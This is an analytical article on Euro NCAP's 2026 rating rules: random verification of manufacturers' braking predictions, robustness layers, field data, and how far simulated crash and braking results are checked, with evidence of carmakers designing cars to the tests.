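Euro NCAP draws five of the green standard cells. The car avoids the collision in three of them. In the fourth, it hits the target car, and the manufacturer pays for two more runs. The car stops in time in only one of those, so the cell fails. In the fifth, the car also hits the target on its first run, but it stops in time in both extra runs, so the cell passes.

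The result is four passes out of five. The manufacturer keeps 80% of 4.5 points, or 3.6, whichever form of evidence it used.

Now suppose that the last of those extra runs had gone wrong. The car would have three passes out of five, and the form of evidence would suddenly matter:

| Standard cells passed | Points with virtual testing | Points with a self-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
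| 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A manufacturer with an accepted simulation would lose 0.9 points for that single run, while a self-claiming manufacturer would lose 3.6, even though both cars performed identically on the track.

The extended range works the same way on a smaller scale. If one of its two cells fails, a manufacturer that used virtual testing keeps 0.375 points, and one that self-claimed its results keeps none. With three standard passes and one extended pass, the manufacturer that used virtual testing gets a total of 3.075 points before any robustness points, and the one that self-claimed gets none.

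If a manufacturer's self-claim for crossing cars fails verification, the manufacturer loses points only in that scenario. It keeps its points for crossing motorcycles, as long as the checks there go well. On the head-impact grid, by contrast, a bad result at one spot lowers the score for the whole front of the car.

### Cases too dangerous to test

Some cells are beyond what a laboratory can safely drive. The target is a soft dummy vehicle on a low moving platform, and platforms have limits on speed and braking. At high closing speeds a failed test could also damage the car or injure someone. Euro NCAP calls these cells "corner cases" and excludes them from routine testing:

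- a car ahead that brakes from more than 100 km/h
- a motorcycle ahead that brakes from more than 80 km/h
- a car or motorcycle that travels at more than 60 km/h in the turning and crossing scenarios
- every head-on case, at any speed

These cells make up as many as 126 of the 467 in the grids for cars and motorcycles, although their name suggests rare exceptions. The head-on scenarios alone are worth 5 of the 60 points, and a manufacturer can earn those points without the laboratory driving any head-on tests.

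The secretariat still picks cases at random from those the manufacturer claims, and the manufacturer must support each with a simulation or data from its own test track. The secretariat picks as many as in the ordinary draw, so a head-on scenario needs evidence for four standard cases and two extended ones. A manufacturer that simulates corner cases must also simulate the ordinary cells of that scenario. Euro NCAP can physically test any of the claims.

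The random choice stops a manufacturer from presenting only its best cases, but it is a weaker check than an independent test. The protocol doesn't specify whether the data must already exist when the secretariat makes its choice. If the data can be produced later, a manufacturer could run the chosen tests afterwards and repeat them until it got a good result.

The October 2025 version had no separate class for these cases and didn't exclude them from the laboratory's draw. It called for evidence only from self-claiming manufacturers, but on every such case they claimed. It included head-on cases only above 70 km/h. The July version calls for evidence on fewer cases, but from all manufacturers, and moves the slower head-on tests off the track. The stated reasons are the limits of the platforms and the risk of damage or injury.

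### How Euro NCAP checked braking predictions before

Manufacturers predicted emergency-braking results before the 2026 rules, but their predictions covered much less. Under Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2019), they predicted colours only for a stationary car ahead and a slower car ahead. The grid for automatic braking had about 100 cells, covering five overlaps between the cars and speeds in steps of 5 km/h. The sponsor paid for 20 randomly chosen checks, ten of braking and ten of warnings, and the manufacturer could pay for up to ten more of each. Euro NCAP already excluded cells predicted red from these checks.

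If a manufacturer sent no predictions, the laboratory tested every cell, except those it could skip by using shortcuts. For example, it could raise the speed by 10 km/h after a successful run, and it could stop testing once the car barely slowed before impact.

Euro NCAP's *Test Protocol* (2023) kept this approach for the same two scenarios, with ten checks of braking and five of warnings. It also listed several newer scenarios, which the laboratory tested without sampling. The laboratory ran all four cases in which a car ahead braked and all nine in which the test car turned across the path of an oncoming car. When another car crossed the test car's path, the laboratory ran every combination of speeds for which the manufacturer expected points, up to 30 for braking. The manufacturer's predictions for that scenario mainly let the laboratory skip tests in which the car was expected to score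 no points.

In 2023, Euro NCAP already scored the head-on scenarios from a dossier in which the manufacturer described its system and presented evidence from its own tests and from real traffic. Euro NCAP could run physical tests but didn't have to. The random choice of cases is new in the 2026 rules.

In 2023, Euro NCAP corrected scores in the two scenarios with a random draw by applying a factor, as it did for head impacts. It used one factor for braking and another for warnings. In its scoring example, a car has 12 of the 14 available points in the scenario with a stationary car ahead, or 85.7%, and a braking factor of 1.02 raises this to 87.4%. A warning factor of 0.95 lowers the warning score from 0.5 to 0.475.

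The tolerance was also 2 km/h then, but the colours were easier to earn. A car that approached a stationary car at 50 km/h and hit it at 4 km/h still counted as green, and with the tolerance, a green prediction counted as correct for impact speeds up to 7 km/h. In the 2026 example, at 60 km/h, green means no contact, and a green prediction counts as correct only if any impact is below 2 km/h. In the crossing scenario, a car could get half the points in 2023 by slowing by at least 30 km/h before the crash. It now gets none unless it avoids the crash.

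| | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids with a random draw | Stationary or slower car ahead | The same | All scenarios, though head-on cases need evidence instead of a test |
| Checks | 10 braking, 10 warning | 10 braking, 5 warning | 3 to 5 standard and 2 extended per grid |
| Turning and crossing cars | Turning only, nine cases | Every turning case and every crossing case claimed | Random draw |
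| Effect on the score | | Correction factor, above or below 1 | Share of the claim kept, never above 100% |

Car-to-car track testing has decreased while the grids have grown. In 2023, a car that avoided every crossing collision by braking alone needed about 58 track tests, and in 2026 the same car needs 27, not counting repeats. Over the same period, the number of cells, excluding head-on cases, rose from about 170 to 259. More of the score now comes from cells that only the manufacturer has checked.

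A wrong prediction also lowers the score more under the 2026 rules. In 2023, if a manufacturer predicted green for all ten braking checks and one came out yellow, the correction factor was 0.975, so the manufacturer lost 2.5% of its predicted score for those grids. In 2026, if one of three cells predicted green comes out yellow, the manufacturer loses a third of the standard score for that scenario, unless the extra runs prevent the loss. Cells that turn out better than predicted no longer offset this loss.

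The protocols give no reason for dropping the correction factor. One possible reason is the small number of checks per scenario. With three checks, predicted as two yellows and an orange, a single cell one colour better than predicted would have raised the factor to 1.125 and the scenario's score by an eighth. Counting passes also suits the turning and crossing scenarios, where a cell is either green or red. But neither point explains why self-claims and simulations lose points at such different rates, and Euro NCAP's rules don't explain it either.

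## Checks between and beyond the grid points

Even if every prediction on a grid is correct, a buyer can't be sure how the car performs under conditions the grid leaves out. Some lie between the cells. The grid for a stationary car ahead has a row every 10 km/h, so the manufacturer makes no prediction for 45 km/h. Others, such as a litter bin beside a pedestrian or low sun shining into the camera, lie outside the grid because its rows and columns cover only speeds and impact positions.

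Performance between the cells is usually easy to guess. A car that stops in time at 40 and 50 km/h will very probably stop in time at 45. But manufacturers know which conditions earn points, so they have a reason to concentrate on those and neglect the rest. There is good evidence that some have done so.

### Evidence of designing to the test

The clearest case comes from the "small overlap" crash test, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US rating programme funded by insurers, introduced in 2012. The car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer 25% of its front, so the impact bypasses most of the structure that normally absorbs a crash. IIHS ran the test only on the driver's side, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. Thirteen manufacturers quickly changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then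 earned the top rating, "good".

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had a good rating on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have rated "good" on the passenger's side. Three would have rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

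When engineers removed the bumper covers, they saw that the RAV4 and the Rogue had different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side. IIHS suspects that their makers used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side, which nobody can detect by looking.

Seven cars are a small sample, and IIHS chose them for their good driver-side ratings, so a few would probably have done worse in any second test. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also stiffen the driver's side a little. But none of this comes close to explaining a 13-inch difference, and another comparison makes chance an even less likely explanation. IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V on the passenger's side in its older "moderate overlap" test, which involves 40% of the car's front, and both did about as well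 as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that test on the opposite side of the car, so a manufacturer with a global market has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it had rated cars only on the driver's side, which was the only side the RAV4 protected well in that test.

No manufacturer had broken a rule or made a false claim. IIHS had even encouraged them to improve the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. It responded by considering whether to rate the passenger's side too, which would in effect add another cell to the grid.

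For emergency braking, the evidence is more recent but less precise. Euro NCAP's researchers tried 20 variations of two standard tests on four cars. In one test a pedestrian runs out from the far side of the road, and in the other a stationary car is ahead. The researchers added speed bumps, traffic cones and parked vehicles, dressed the pedestrian dummy in a dark dress or a high-visibility jacket, turned the target car to other angles, and made the test car weave slightly. Palao, Schram and colleagues report in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that some cars with high scores in the standard tests braked far less effectively after such small changes. Across the wider research, changing only the speed and impact position did little to worsen most cars' performance until there was much less time to react, so the problems were mostly beyond the grid rather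 than between its points.

The paper doesn't name the cars or give the number of runs, and two of its authors work for Euro NCAP, which was making the case for new rules. Fragile braking also doesn't prove that anyone tuned a car to the test, since recognising a pedestrian in a cluttered street is harder. Adriano Palao, the lead author, goes further in Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, accusing some manufacturers of tuning their systems to do well in the tests and not in real traffic, though he credits others with a thorough approach. If he is right, engineers made that choice during development, so the car doesn't need to recognise a test, as an AI agent might, to do better in one.

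The variations matter because they are common in real crashes. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues examined German records of 1,017 crashes in which a car going straight ahead hit a pedestrian crossing its path. Crashes of this type account for 63% to 82% of pedestrian deaths in collisions with cars, depending on the database. Something blocked the view in 41% of the 1,017 crashes. The researchers work for a test track, two carmakers, a traffic-measurement firm and two insurers, and their project proposed test layouts that Euro NCAP then used.

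### Robustness layers, step by step

In response, Euro NCAP's 2026 rules enlarge the grids. The scenario in which a car ahead brakes, for example, has grown from four test cases to a grid of eleven speed combinations and seven impact positions. The rules also add robustness layers, each of which makes one small change to a standard test.

There are thirteen layers. Eight "perception" layers change what the car's sensors have to cope with, such as rain or glare, and rest mainly on the manufacturer's own data. The other five, the "decision and control" layers, change how the target moves or how the test car is driven, and laboratories check them on the track:

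| Layer | Change to the standard test |
|---|---|
| Driver input | A person takes over from the steering and speed robots a few seconds before the collision |
| Target speed | Between 2 and 5 km/h faster or slower |
| Target acceleration | The vehicle ahead brakes harder or more gently by 2 metres per second squared |
| Starting position | A pedestrian starts closer to the car's path, for example, or the gap to the vehicle ahead changes by half a second |
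| Heading | The target faces 10 or 20 degrees away from its usual direction |

For the driver-input layer, the driver must drive in a relaxed way and not watch the target. The protocol suggests that they look at a phone or the car's screen so they don't react to the target.

The check works as follows:

1. The manufacturer states which layers the car can cope with in each scenario. It supports the claim with simulation or simply makes it. For driver input, it explains which movements of the wheel or pedals switch off the automatic braking.
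2. Euro NCAP draws one of the claimed decision and control layers at random for each scenario.
3. The laboratory adds that change to the verification tests in the standard range. If the car performs as required in all of them, the layer stands, and the laboratory doesn't need to repeat the tests without it.
4. If the car falls short in any of these tests, the layer fails for the whole scenario. The laboratory repeats that test without the change and runs the remaining ones without it too.
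5. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same kind of collision partner, it fails in every scenario with that partner. The four kinds are cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists.

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car copes with changes in a pedestrian's speed. This layer applies to four scenarios: an adult crossing from the near side, an adult crossing from the far side, a child running out from behind parked cars, and an adult crossing a road into which the car is turning. If the car fails this layer in the first two scenarios, the manufacturer also loses the layer in the other two, even if the laboratory drew different layers for those scenarios.

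Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (Technical Bulletin CA 002, 2026) gives exact layouts for many of the changes. In one, the adult crossing from the near side moves at 8 km/h instead of 5. In another, the same pedestrian starts 3 metres from the middle of the car's path instead of 4. A pedestrian moving at 5 km/h covers that one-metre difference in about 0.7 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 10 metres in that time.

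Euro NCAP requires less of the car in these harder versions and accepts any result except red. When the pedestrian walks 2 km/h slower than usual, the car must do at least as well as in the standard test. The protocol isn't entirely consistent here, because its general rule counts any colour worse than the prediction as a failure.

### What a layer is worth

A manufacturer can earn robustness points in a scenario only if it has at least half of the standard points there. The points then depend on how many of the applicable layers it claims:

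robustness score = maximum robustness score × claimed layers ÷ applicable layers

If a scenario is worth 0.75 points and eight layers apply, each layer is worth about 0.09. A manufacturer that claims six layers gets 0.56 points, and if the layer drawn for testing fails, the score presumably drops to 0.47.

That is a very small penalty. All the layers together are worth 6 of the 60 points for frontal collisions, and a manufacturer that claims none of them gets ordinary tests. Palao and colleagues concede that a car can still get a moderate to good overall rating with little robustness, but they expect Euro NCAP to give robustness more weight in future.

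The draw also covers few of the layers. Ten apply to the adult pedestrian crossing from the near side, but only four can enter the draw, and the laboratory tests one of them. The draw never combines layers, although a real pedestrian may be walking fast, in the dark and past a parked van. Petersson and colleagues point out that changing one thing per test can't capture every important cause of a crash.

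The layers are also published, so an engineer can still design to the test by looking up that the fast pedestrian moves at 8 km/h and tuning the car for 8 km/h as well as 5. This takes more work than tuning for one speed, and a system that copes with both will probably cope with 6 and 7.

### Weather, glare and clutter

The perception layers are harder to check. Four of them never get a verification test:

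- a different type of target, such as a van instead of a car
- a different appearance, such as unusual colours or clothing
- rain, fog, or dirt and ice
- glare from a low sun

The other four are darkness, headlamp glare, street clutter and changes to whatever blocks the view. They never enter the random draw, but Euro NCAP's secretariat can ask a laboratory to test them. CA 002 includes layouts for many of these cases, such as a dark SUV parked just past the pedestrian's path, a row of bollards, and an oncoming car stopped at night with its headlights on.

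Perception layers make up most of the robustness claims. Across the 21 scenarios there are 177 combinations of a scenario and a layer that applies to it, and 122 of them, or 69%, involve perception layers. For these, the manufacturer submits "field data", meaning evidence mostly from real traffic. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks for:

- the type and position of each sensor
- how the manufacturer collected the data, for example with test drivers or from customers' cars
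- the distance driven, with shares for road type, night driving, weather and road surface
- how often the system detected relevant objects, how often it classified them correctly, and how often it braked without cause
- at least three video clips of 3 to 5 seconds for each layer and kind of collision partner, which show the system recognising the target

The file would be useful if every manufacturer completed it, but manufacturers may leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive and offer other evidence instead. Euro NCAP sets no pass marks for the detection rates. It judges whether the manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate the system, and it accepts weaker performance in bad conditions if the manufacturer can explain it and the function doesn't become completely unavailable.

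The clips are weak evidence. The manufacturer chooses them, so it could submit three good ones however often the system had missed. They show that the system recognised a pedestrian in the rain, but not that the car would have stopped. Euro NCAP relies for that on the manufacturer's declaration that the car's collision-avoidance strategy stays the same in these conditions. The template also groups claims by collision partner rather than scenario, so as little as nine seconds of video could illustrate a bad-weather claim for all five pedestrian scenarios.

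Euro NCAP can question the file and order a track test for four of the layers. The template doesn't require the raw recordings, so it would be difficult to recalculate a detection rate. Outsiders can't check anything because the files stay confidential. Palao and colleagues admit that the programme is "not fully independent" in this area. They call the arrangement transitional and say that Euro NCAP is looking for ways to depend less on manufacturers' data. It's hard to see what else Euro NCAP could have done in 2026, since laboratories can't schedule conditions such as fog. But a buyer should trust these points much less than the ones that laboratories check.

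### Speed limits on public roads

Euro NCAP has already replaced a small, predictable test with a large sample of real conditions for speed limit recognition. Until 2025 it used a 100 km route, and according to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the car often encountered only one set of road markings per country. Now laboratories drive at least 2,000 km through three to five countries. Cameras, radar and lidar on the car record the actual speed limits for comparison with those the car displays.

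Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) requires the laboratory to spread this distance across countries and road types, with at least 10% of the whole distance driven at night. Each country must account for at least 20% of the route. In each country, 5% to 10% of the distance is on urban roads, 20% to 30% on roads between towns and at least 60% on motorways.

The car earns two points if it shows the correct limit for more than 80% of the distance. It earns another two if it handles enough individual events correctly, such as a change of limit. It normally has to show a new limit within two seconds. The threshold for events is also 80%, but with an allowance of 10%. The event measure can reveal errors that have little effect on the distance measure. A motorway limit can stay the same for many kilometres, so a car could do well on distance while missing most of the signs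 in towns.

The manufacturer makes no predictions for this test, and the drive produces thousands of observations, compared with three to five checks on a braking grid. This is possible because speed limits change constantly and a display error does no harm with a trained driver at the wheel. Emergency braking can't be tested this way because testers would have to wait for children to run into the road.

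Some points here still rest on the manufacturer's evidence. A car can earn up to three more points for speed limits that are harder to read, such as those that apply only in rain or appear on electronic signs. For these points, the manufacturer submits a dossier based on its own drives of about 400 km, apparently in each country.

### From points to a domain

Michiel van Ratingen, Euro NCAP's secretary general, wants to give up fixed test points in general. Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing* that van Ratingen plans to define a "domain" instead, such as everything between two speeds and two configurations. Within that domain, he says, "we will basically test whatever we think is interesting to test". He blames the rating itself for carmakers' current habit of designing to the tests, since a company that pays its engineers to deliver five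 stars will get a car optimised for five stars.

Van Ratingen describes the 2026 braking rules as a step in this direction. The step is modest, because Euro NCAP still draws its tests from numbered cells and adds changes from a list. The next major revision, in 2029, should go further. Palao and colleagues expect manufacturers to declare the ranges of speed, impact position and target angle within which the car performs. Euro NCAP would then assess performance across many combinations of these, adding changes in light or weather. This would require more simulation and more driving on real roads. Euro NCAP is also due to add robustness layers for low-speed collisions, which currently have none.

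On-road checks will expand to other driver-assistance systems in 2029, according to Smy. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* mentions research into such tests for lane-keeping and driver monitoring.

A manufacturer might declare a range, claiming, for example, that its car avoids a stationary car at any speed from 10 to 60 km/h and at any position across its front. Euro NCAP could then test 47 km/h at 38% of the car's width. The manufacturer couldn't try every combination beforehand, so it would need a system with some margin throughout the range, which is what a buyer wants.

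### What manufacturers lose

Wider tests require more time and money from manufacturers. AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026* reports that engineers need substantially more runs before they can be confident of a result. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and so benefits from the increase, but the number of runs needed has almost certainly risen.

More variations also strengthen the incentive to build a car that brakes too readily. Petersson and colleagues list the balance between justified and needless braking among the unsolved problems. Long drives on ordinary roads might reveal a car that brakes for people who are only standing at the kerb.

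Fairness between cars is a harder problem, because two equally good cars may score differently if they happen to face different conditions. Euro NCAP has so far limited this by fixing the size of each variation and leaving out variations that laboratories couldn't repeat reliably. Palao and colleagues also defend the gradual introduction between 2026 and 2029 as giving manufacturers a predictable path.

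Manufacturers can fairly expect to know the limits of the domain, the tolerance and the penalty before they design a car. They have much less reason to know the test points, because they would mainly use that knowledge to do better at those points than elsewhere. On this view, the domain approach is worthwhile despite its drawbacks, provided that Euro NCAP draws the points at random. Van Ratingen's phrase about testing whatever seems interesting suggests that staff would choose them instead. That would find more weaknesses per test, but it would also bring back the reliance on individual judgement that was the main flaw of the old head-impact method.

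## Simulated results and the checking of the simulation

When a car does as well as predicted in a self-claimed cell, the result supports the other claims only to the extent that the tested cells are typical. In virtual testing, by contrast, all the claims come from one model of the car, and the physical tests check whether this model behaves like the real car. If it does, Euro NCAP accepts its results for cases that nobody tests.

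A few tests can therefore support many claims, but only if the model is about as accurate in the untested cases as in the tested ones, and the manufacturer used the same model for both. Euro NCAP doesn't get the model, which manufacturers want to keep secret, so it has to judge from the output.

### The procedure for emergency braking

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) describes the process for braking and steering systems:

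1. The manufacturer writes a dossier on its simulation, its models and the car's sensors.
2. It runs its own track tests and compares them with simulations of the same cells, using Euro NCAP's scripts.
3. It simulates the grid and turns the results into colour predictions.
4. Euro NCAP draws cells at random, and the manufacturer uploads detailed simulation data for them.
5. A laboratory tests those cells on the track.
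6. Euro NCAP's server compares the measured data with the simulated data. If they don't agree well enough, the manufacturer may get to simulate the cells again.

The protocol requires the manufacturer to keep its models the same throughout, which should stop it from tuning them to the track results before a rerun. But the protocol doesn't list what the manufacturer may change.

The manufacturer's own comparison in step 2 can be narrow. Euro NCAP sorts the frontal scenarios into longitudinal, turning and crossing clusters. For the longitudinal cluster, the manufacturer has to compare the corner cells of the grid for a stationary car, plus three to five other cells. For turning, the corner cells of the grid for an oncoming car are enough. For crossing, a grid with an adult pedestrian also represents cars, motorcycles and cyclists.

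The random draw fills most of these gaps because it covers nearly every scenario. The exception is head-on collisions. Laboratories don't normally test these, although they belong to the longitudinal cluster. A manufacturer can therefore support its head-on claims with a model that the laboratory has compared only with cases where the target stood still or moved in the same direction as the car.

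### How closely the simulation must match

The main measure of agreement is ISO/TS 18571, an international specification for comparing two curves, such as the measured and simulated deceleration of a car. It gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means the curves are identical. How close the simulated curve stays to the measured one determines 40% of the score, and how well the two match in timing, size and slope determines 20% each.

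For braking, the server compares the car's forward acceleration from 0.2 seconds before the automatic braking starts until the end of the test. It first shifts the simulated curve so that braking starts at the same moment in both. The score therefore shows whether the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one, but not whether it brakes as early. Separate limits on the error cover that:

| Largest permitted error | Longitudinal | Turning | Crossing |
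|---|---|---|---|
| Start of automatic braking | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.25 s |
| Start of the warning | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Distance left to the target | 1 m | none set | none set |
| Impact speed | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |

The curve score must reach 0.5. All these values are provisional and need confirmation from more data, according to the first version of the protocol, which Euro NCAP published in March 2025.

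The error limits apply only in the standard range. In the extended range, Euro NCAP judges the model by the curve score alone, so a simulation could start braking half a second too early and still count as accurate. If the real car did worse than predicted, the manufacturer would lose points for that cell, but the model would still pass.

The checks on the model and on the colour are separate and can give different results. Suppose a car approaches a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h. If the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits the motorcycle at 3 km/h, the green prediction fails, because the tolerance for colours is only 2 km/h. The model still passes on impact speed, because its tolerance is 1 metre per second, or 3.6 km/h. If the simulated car hits the motorcycle at 8 km/h and the real one stops, the yellow prediction holds, but the model fails because it is wrong by 2.2 metres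 per second. A manufacturer can make a self-claim less likely to fail by predicting worse results than it expects, but a model that is too pessimistic fails its own check.

At least 75% of the verification tests in a cluster must meet the criteria. If fewer do, the manufacturer loses the more lenient scoring given to simulated claims in that cluster. The 75% figure isn't marked as provisional.

Allowing a quarter of the tests to disagree with the simulation is lenient when the failures may have a common cause. If a manufacturer simulates every crossing scenario and claims points throughout, the draw produces up to 59 track tests in that cluster, and 14 of them may disagree. Fifteen of the 59 involve pedestrians in the dark. The model could be wrong in 14 of these 15 and still be acceptable for the whole cluster, although the manufacturer would probably lose points on the night-time grids.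 A separate minimum for each scenario would prevent this, but with five tests per grid it would also reject some good models by chance.

### What "perfect perception" leaves out

Darkness is a realistic example because the protocol lets manufacturers assume "perfect perception". The virtual sensors must have the same position, range and viewing angles as the real ones. Once an object is in view and the sensors have classified it, the simulation treats its existence as 100% certain. The definition seems to allow for the time real sensors need to classify an object, but not for failures to classify it.

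Real systems can miss a pedestrian in dark clothes, mistake a cyclist for something else, or lose sight of a target for a moment and hesitate. A simulation with perfect perception leaves out these errors. It mostly tests whether, once the car knows what is ahead, it decides to brake early enough and brakes hard enough to stop in time. The protocol allows some approximation here too, since the braking software in the model need only be "similar" to the software in the car, and the manufacturer may simplify the way the car moves.

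Euro NCAP partly makes up for this by requiring field data instead of simulation for the perception layers. On the standard grid, perception failures can show up only in the track tests. A car that recognises a pedestrian too late will brake later than it did in simulation, and if the difference exceeds 0.25 seconds, the model fails that test. But the laboratory tests only a few cells per grid, in dry weather and with standard dummies, conditions in which recognition is probably at its best.

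### A simulated braking system against a real one

Fahrenkrog and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in 2023, before Euro NCAP set its limits. They simulated 22 rear-end cases in openPASS, an open-source program that BMW, Mercedes and Volkswagen started, and compared each with two track runs of a real car. Their model used idealised sensors and a simplified version of the braking system.

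The simulation matched the track tests well in the nine cases with a stationary car ahead, at 10 to 50 km/h. The simulated and real cars both stopped about half a metre short. In the nine cases with a car ahead moving at 20 km/h, neither car crashed, but the simulated car kept a gap of about 2 metres, while the real car kept about 4 to 8 metres. The match was poor in the four cases with a braking car ahead. The simulated car crashed in three of them, while the real car crashed in only one of its eight runs. In one case, the simulated car started braking 1 second before the expected collision, while the real car started 1.8 and 2 seconds before it.

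This model would fail under Euro NCAP's present limits. The nine cases with a moving car miss the 1-metre limit on remaining distance, so at most 13 of the 22 cases (59%) could pass. That is a harsh test for a model that nobody had tuned for it, and a manufacturer with points at stake would use a better one. Still, the result shows that a good match in the simplest scenario is weak evidence of a good match in a harder one. It also shows that idealised sensors don't always make a simulation too optimistic. Here, the effect of the simplified braking software probably outweighed theirs.

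Fahrenkrog and colleagues conclude that a rating programme should agree on scenario formats, measures and the accuracy it requires, but shouldn't prescribe the simulation tools or the models of the car. Euro NCAP has largely taken this route. It suits manufacturers, but it is also sensible, since Euro NCAP could hardly judge the inner workings of every company's model. The reliability of the simulated results therefore depends almost entirely on the accuracy limits.

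### Far-side crashes

Simulation has a larger role in rating far-side crashes, in which something hits the side of the car away from the driver. The driver's upper body swings across the car, and the main danger is that the head hits the other occupant or the collapsing door. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Side Impact Protocol* (2026) gives 10 points for far-side protection, of which two come from a full-scale pole crash with two dummies in the front seats and eight from simulations by the manufacturer.

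The manufacturer simulates eight cases. The two main ones are a collision with another car and a collision with a pole, both at an angle of 75 degrees. Each is worth 2 points. The other six, the robustness cases, change the angle to 60 or 90 degrees, raise the driver's seat as far as it goes, or do both. Four of these involve the other car and two involve the pole. Each of these two groups is worth 2 points, which the car earns only if the driver's head never enters the red zone and never moves more than one colour zone further than in the main case.

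Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025) sets out how Euro NCAP checks these simulations:

1. The manufacturer shows that its virtual dummy behaves like the physical one.
2. It uploads its simulation results at least two weeks before the sled tests. The server checks them for numerical faults, such as too much of the artificial mass that engineers add to speed up the calculation.
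3. Euro NCAP approves the data and issues a reference number, which must be on the sled and visible in every video.
4. The sled tests take place, and the manufacturer uploads the measurements.
5. The server compares them with the simulations.
6. If the model passes, the results from step 2 count for the rating.

If the model fails, the manufacturer must show that the conditions of the sled test caused the difference. It may then rerun the simulations of the tested cases, changing only the positions of the dummy and belt, the seat's initial compression and the crash pulse (the record of how the car slows down). If the model still fails, Euro NCAP scores only the two main cases, using sled test results, and the car loses the 4 robustness points.

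Under Euro NCAP's *Virtual Far Side Simulation & Assessment Protocol* (2023), the manufacturer carries out both the sled tests and the simulations, so no independent laboratory has to produce the measurements, as one does in the braking tests. Euro NCAP must know the date of the sled tests, and it compares their pulse with the one from its own full-scale crashes. These precautions make it harder to pass off an old or unusually gentle test as the official one, but they wouldn't necessarily reveal that a manufacturer had run a test twice and submitted the result that better matched its simulation.

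In 2024 and 2025, Euro NCAP only monitored the simulated results. The two main cases were always the ones checked on the sled, and the other six were only simulated and earned no points. But a manufacturer that sent no data, or whose model failed, lost half its points for the sled tests. Since 2026, the simulated results have counted, and Euro NCAP picks the two cases for the sled at random. It must pick one main case and one robustness case, and one of the two must use the barrier that represents another car while the other uses the pole, which leaves six possible pairs. Because any of the eight cases may be tested on the sled, a manufacturer can no longer perfect its model for two known cases and neglect the rest.

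### How well the far-side simulations matched

Before introducing these rules, Euro NCAP and the car industry jointly paid for pilot tests of two cars, one of them with an airbag between the front seats. Klug, Schachner and colleagues, in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing*, compared simulations by the manufacturers with sled tests at outside laboratories in seven cases per car. They averaged the ISO scores for the accelerations of the head, lower spine and pelvis:

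| Case | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Other car, 75° | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Other car, 90° | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Pole, 60° | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Pole, 75° | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Pole, 90° | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Pole, 75°, seat raised | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Pole, 60°, seat raised | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The first car's model was about equally accurate in every case, as the method requires. The second car's model was less accurate with the seat raised, and the videos also showed clear differences in that case. The error was on the cautious side, though, because raising the seat increased the head's movement more in the simulation than on the sled.

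None of these scores is high. On the ISO scale, a match is "fair" from 0.58, and Euro NCAP accepts any score above 0.5. Klug and colleagues defend lenient limits by pointing out that a simulation can't be closer to a test than repeated tests are to each other. They ran the 75-degree pole test three times per car, using a different dummy in one or two of the tests. The second car's simulation scored 0.57 against one of these tests and more than 0.6 against the other two, so part of the mismatch came from variation between the tests. The rib measurements matched worst, probably because the ribs moved only about 10 mm, and small movements are hard to predict.

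Euro NCAP combines the scores for a sensor's three directions into one, weighting each by the largest value measured in that direction. If a head sensor peaks at 60 g sideways and 10 g in the other two directions, the sideways score gets three-quarters of the weight. With a sideways score of 0.7 and scores of 0.3 and 0.4 in the other directions, the sensor scores 0.61 and passes. Only the sensors on the head, lower spine, pelvis, shoulder belt and sled must pass. For a robustness case, only the head's rotation and the movement of the car body matter.

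The second criterion concerns the injury readings themselves. If a measured value reaches at least half its limit, the simulated value must satisfy

|measured value − simulated value| ÷ limit < 0.30

Variation between tests can't justify this 30% margin for head movement, which decides most of the score, because head movement differed by less than 2% between repeated tests in the pilots. In a car whose front seats are 700 mm apart, the margin allows an error larger than the 125 mm width of a colour zone. In 2023 Euro NCAP said the 30% was for the monitoring phase and that it planned to reduce it by 2026, but the December 2025 rules still contain it.

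### Frontal crashes

In 2026 Euro NCAP extended the method to frontal crashes, mainly to cover people of different sizes. *Crash Protection Frontal Impact* offers 5 points for two sled tests and 5 for simulations. The sled tests represent crashes at 50 and 56 km/h, and the manufacturer simulates these too, so that Euro NCAP can check the model. The manufacturer also simulates three cases that have no sled test, with other combinations of small, medium and large dummies at 35 and 56 km/h. The manufacturer again supplies all the data, and if the model fails this check, only the sled tests can earn points.

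The two sled cases are the same for every car, so manufacturers know in advance which cases Euro NCAP will use to check their models. In *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts*, Klug, Ressi and colleagues expect the cases to be chosen at random by 2029. Until then, a manufacturer can adjust its model to fit the two known cases, and Euro NCAP has no direct evidence of the model's accuracy in the other three.

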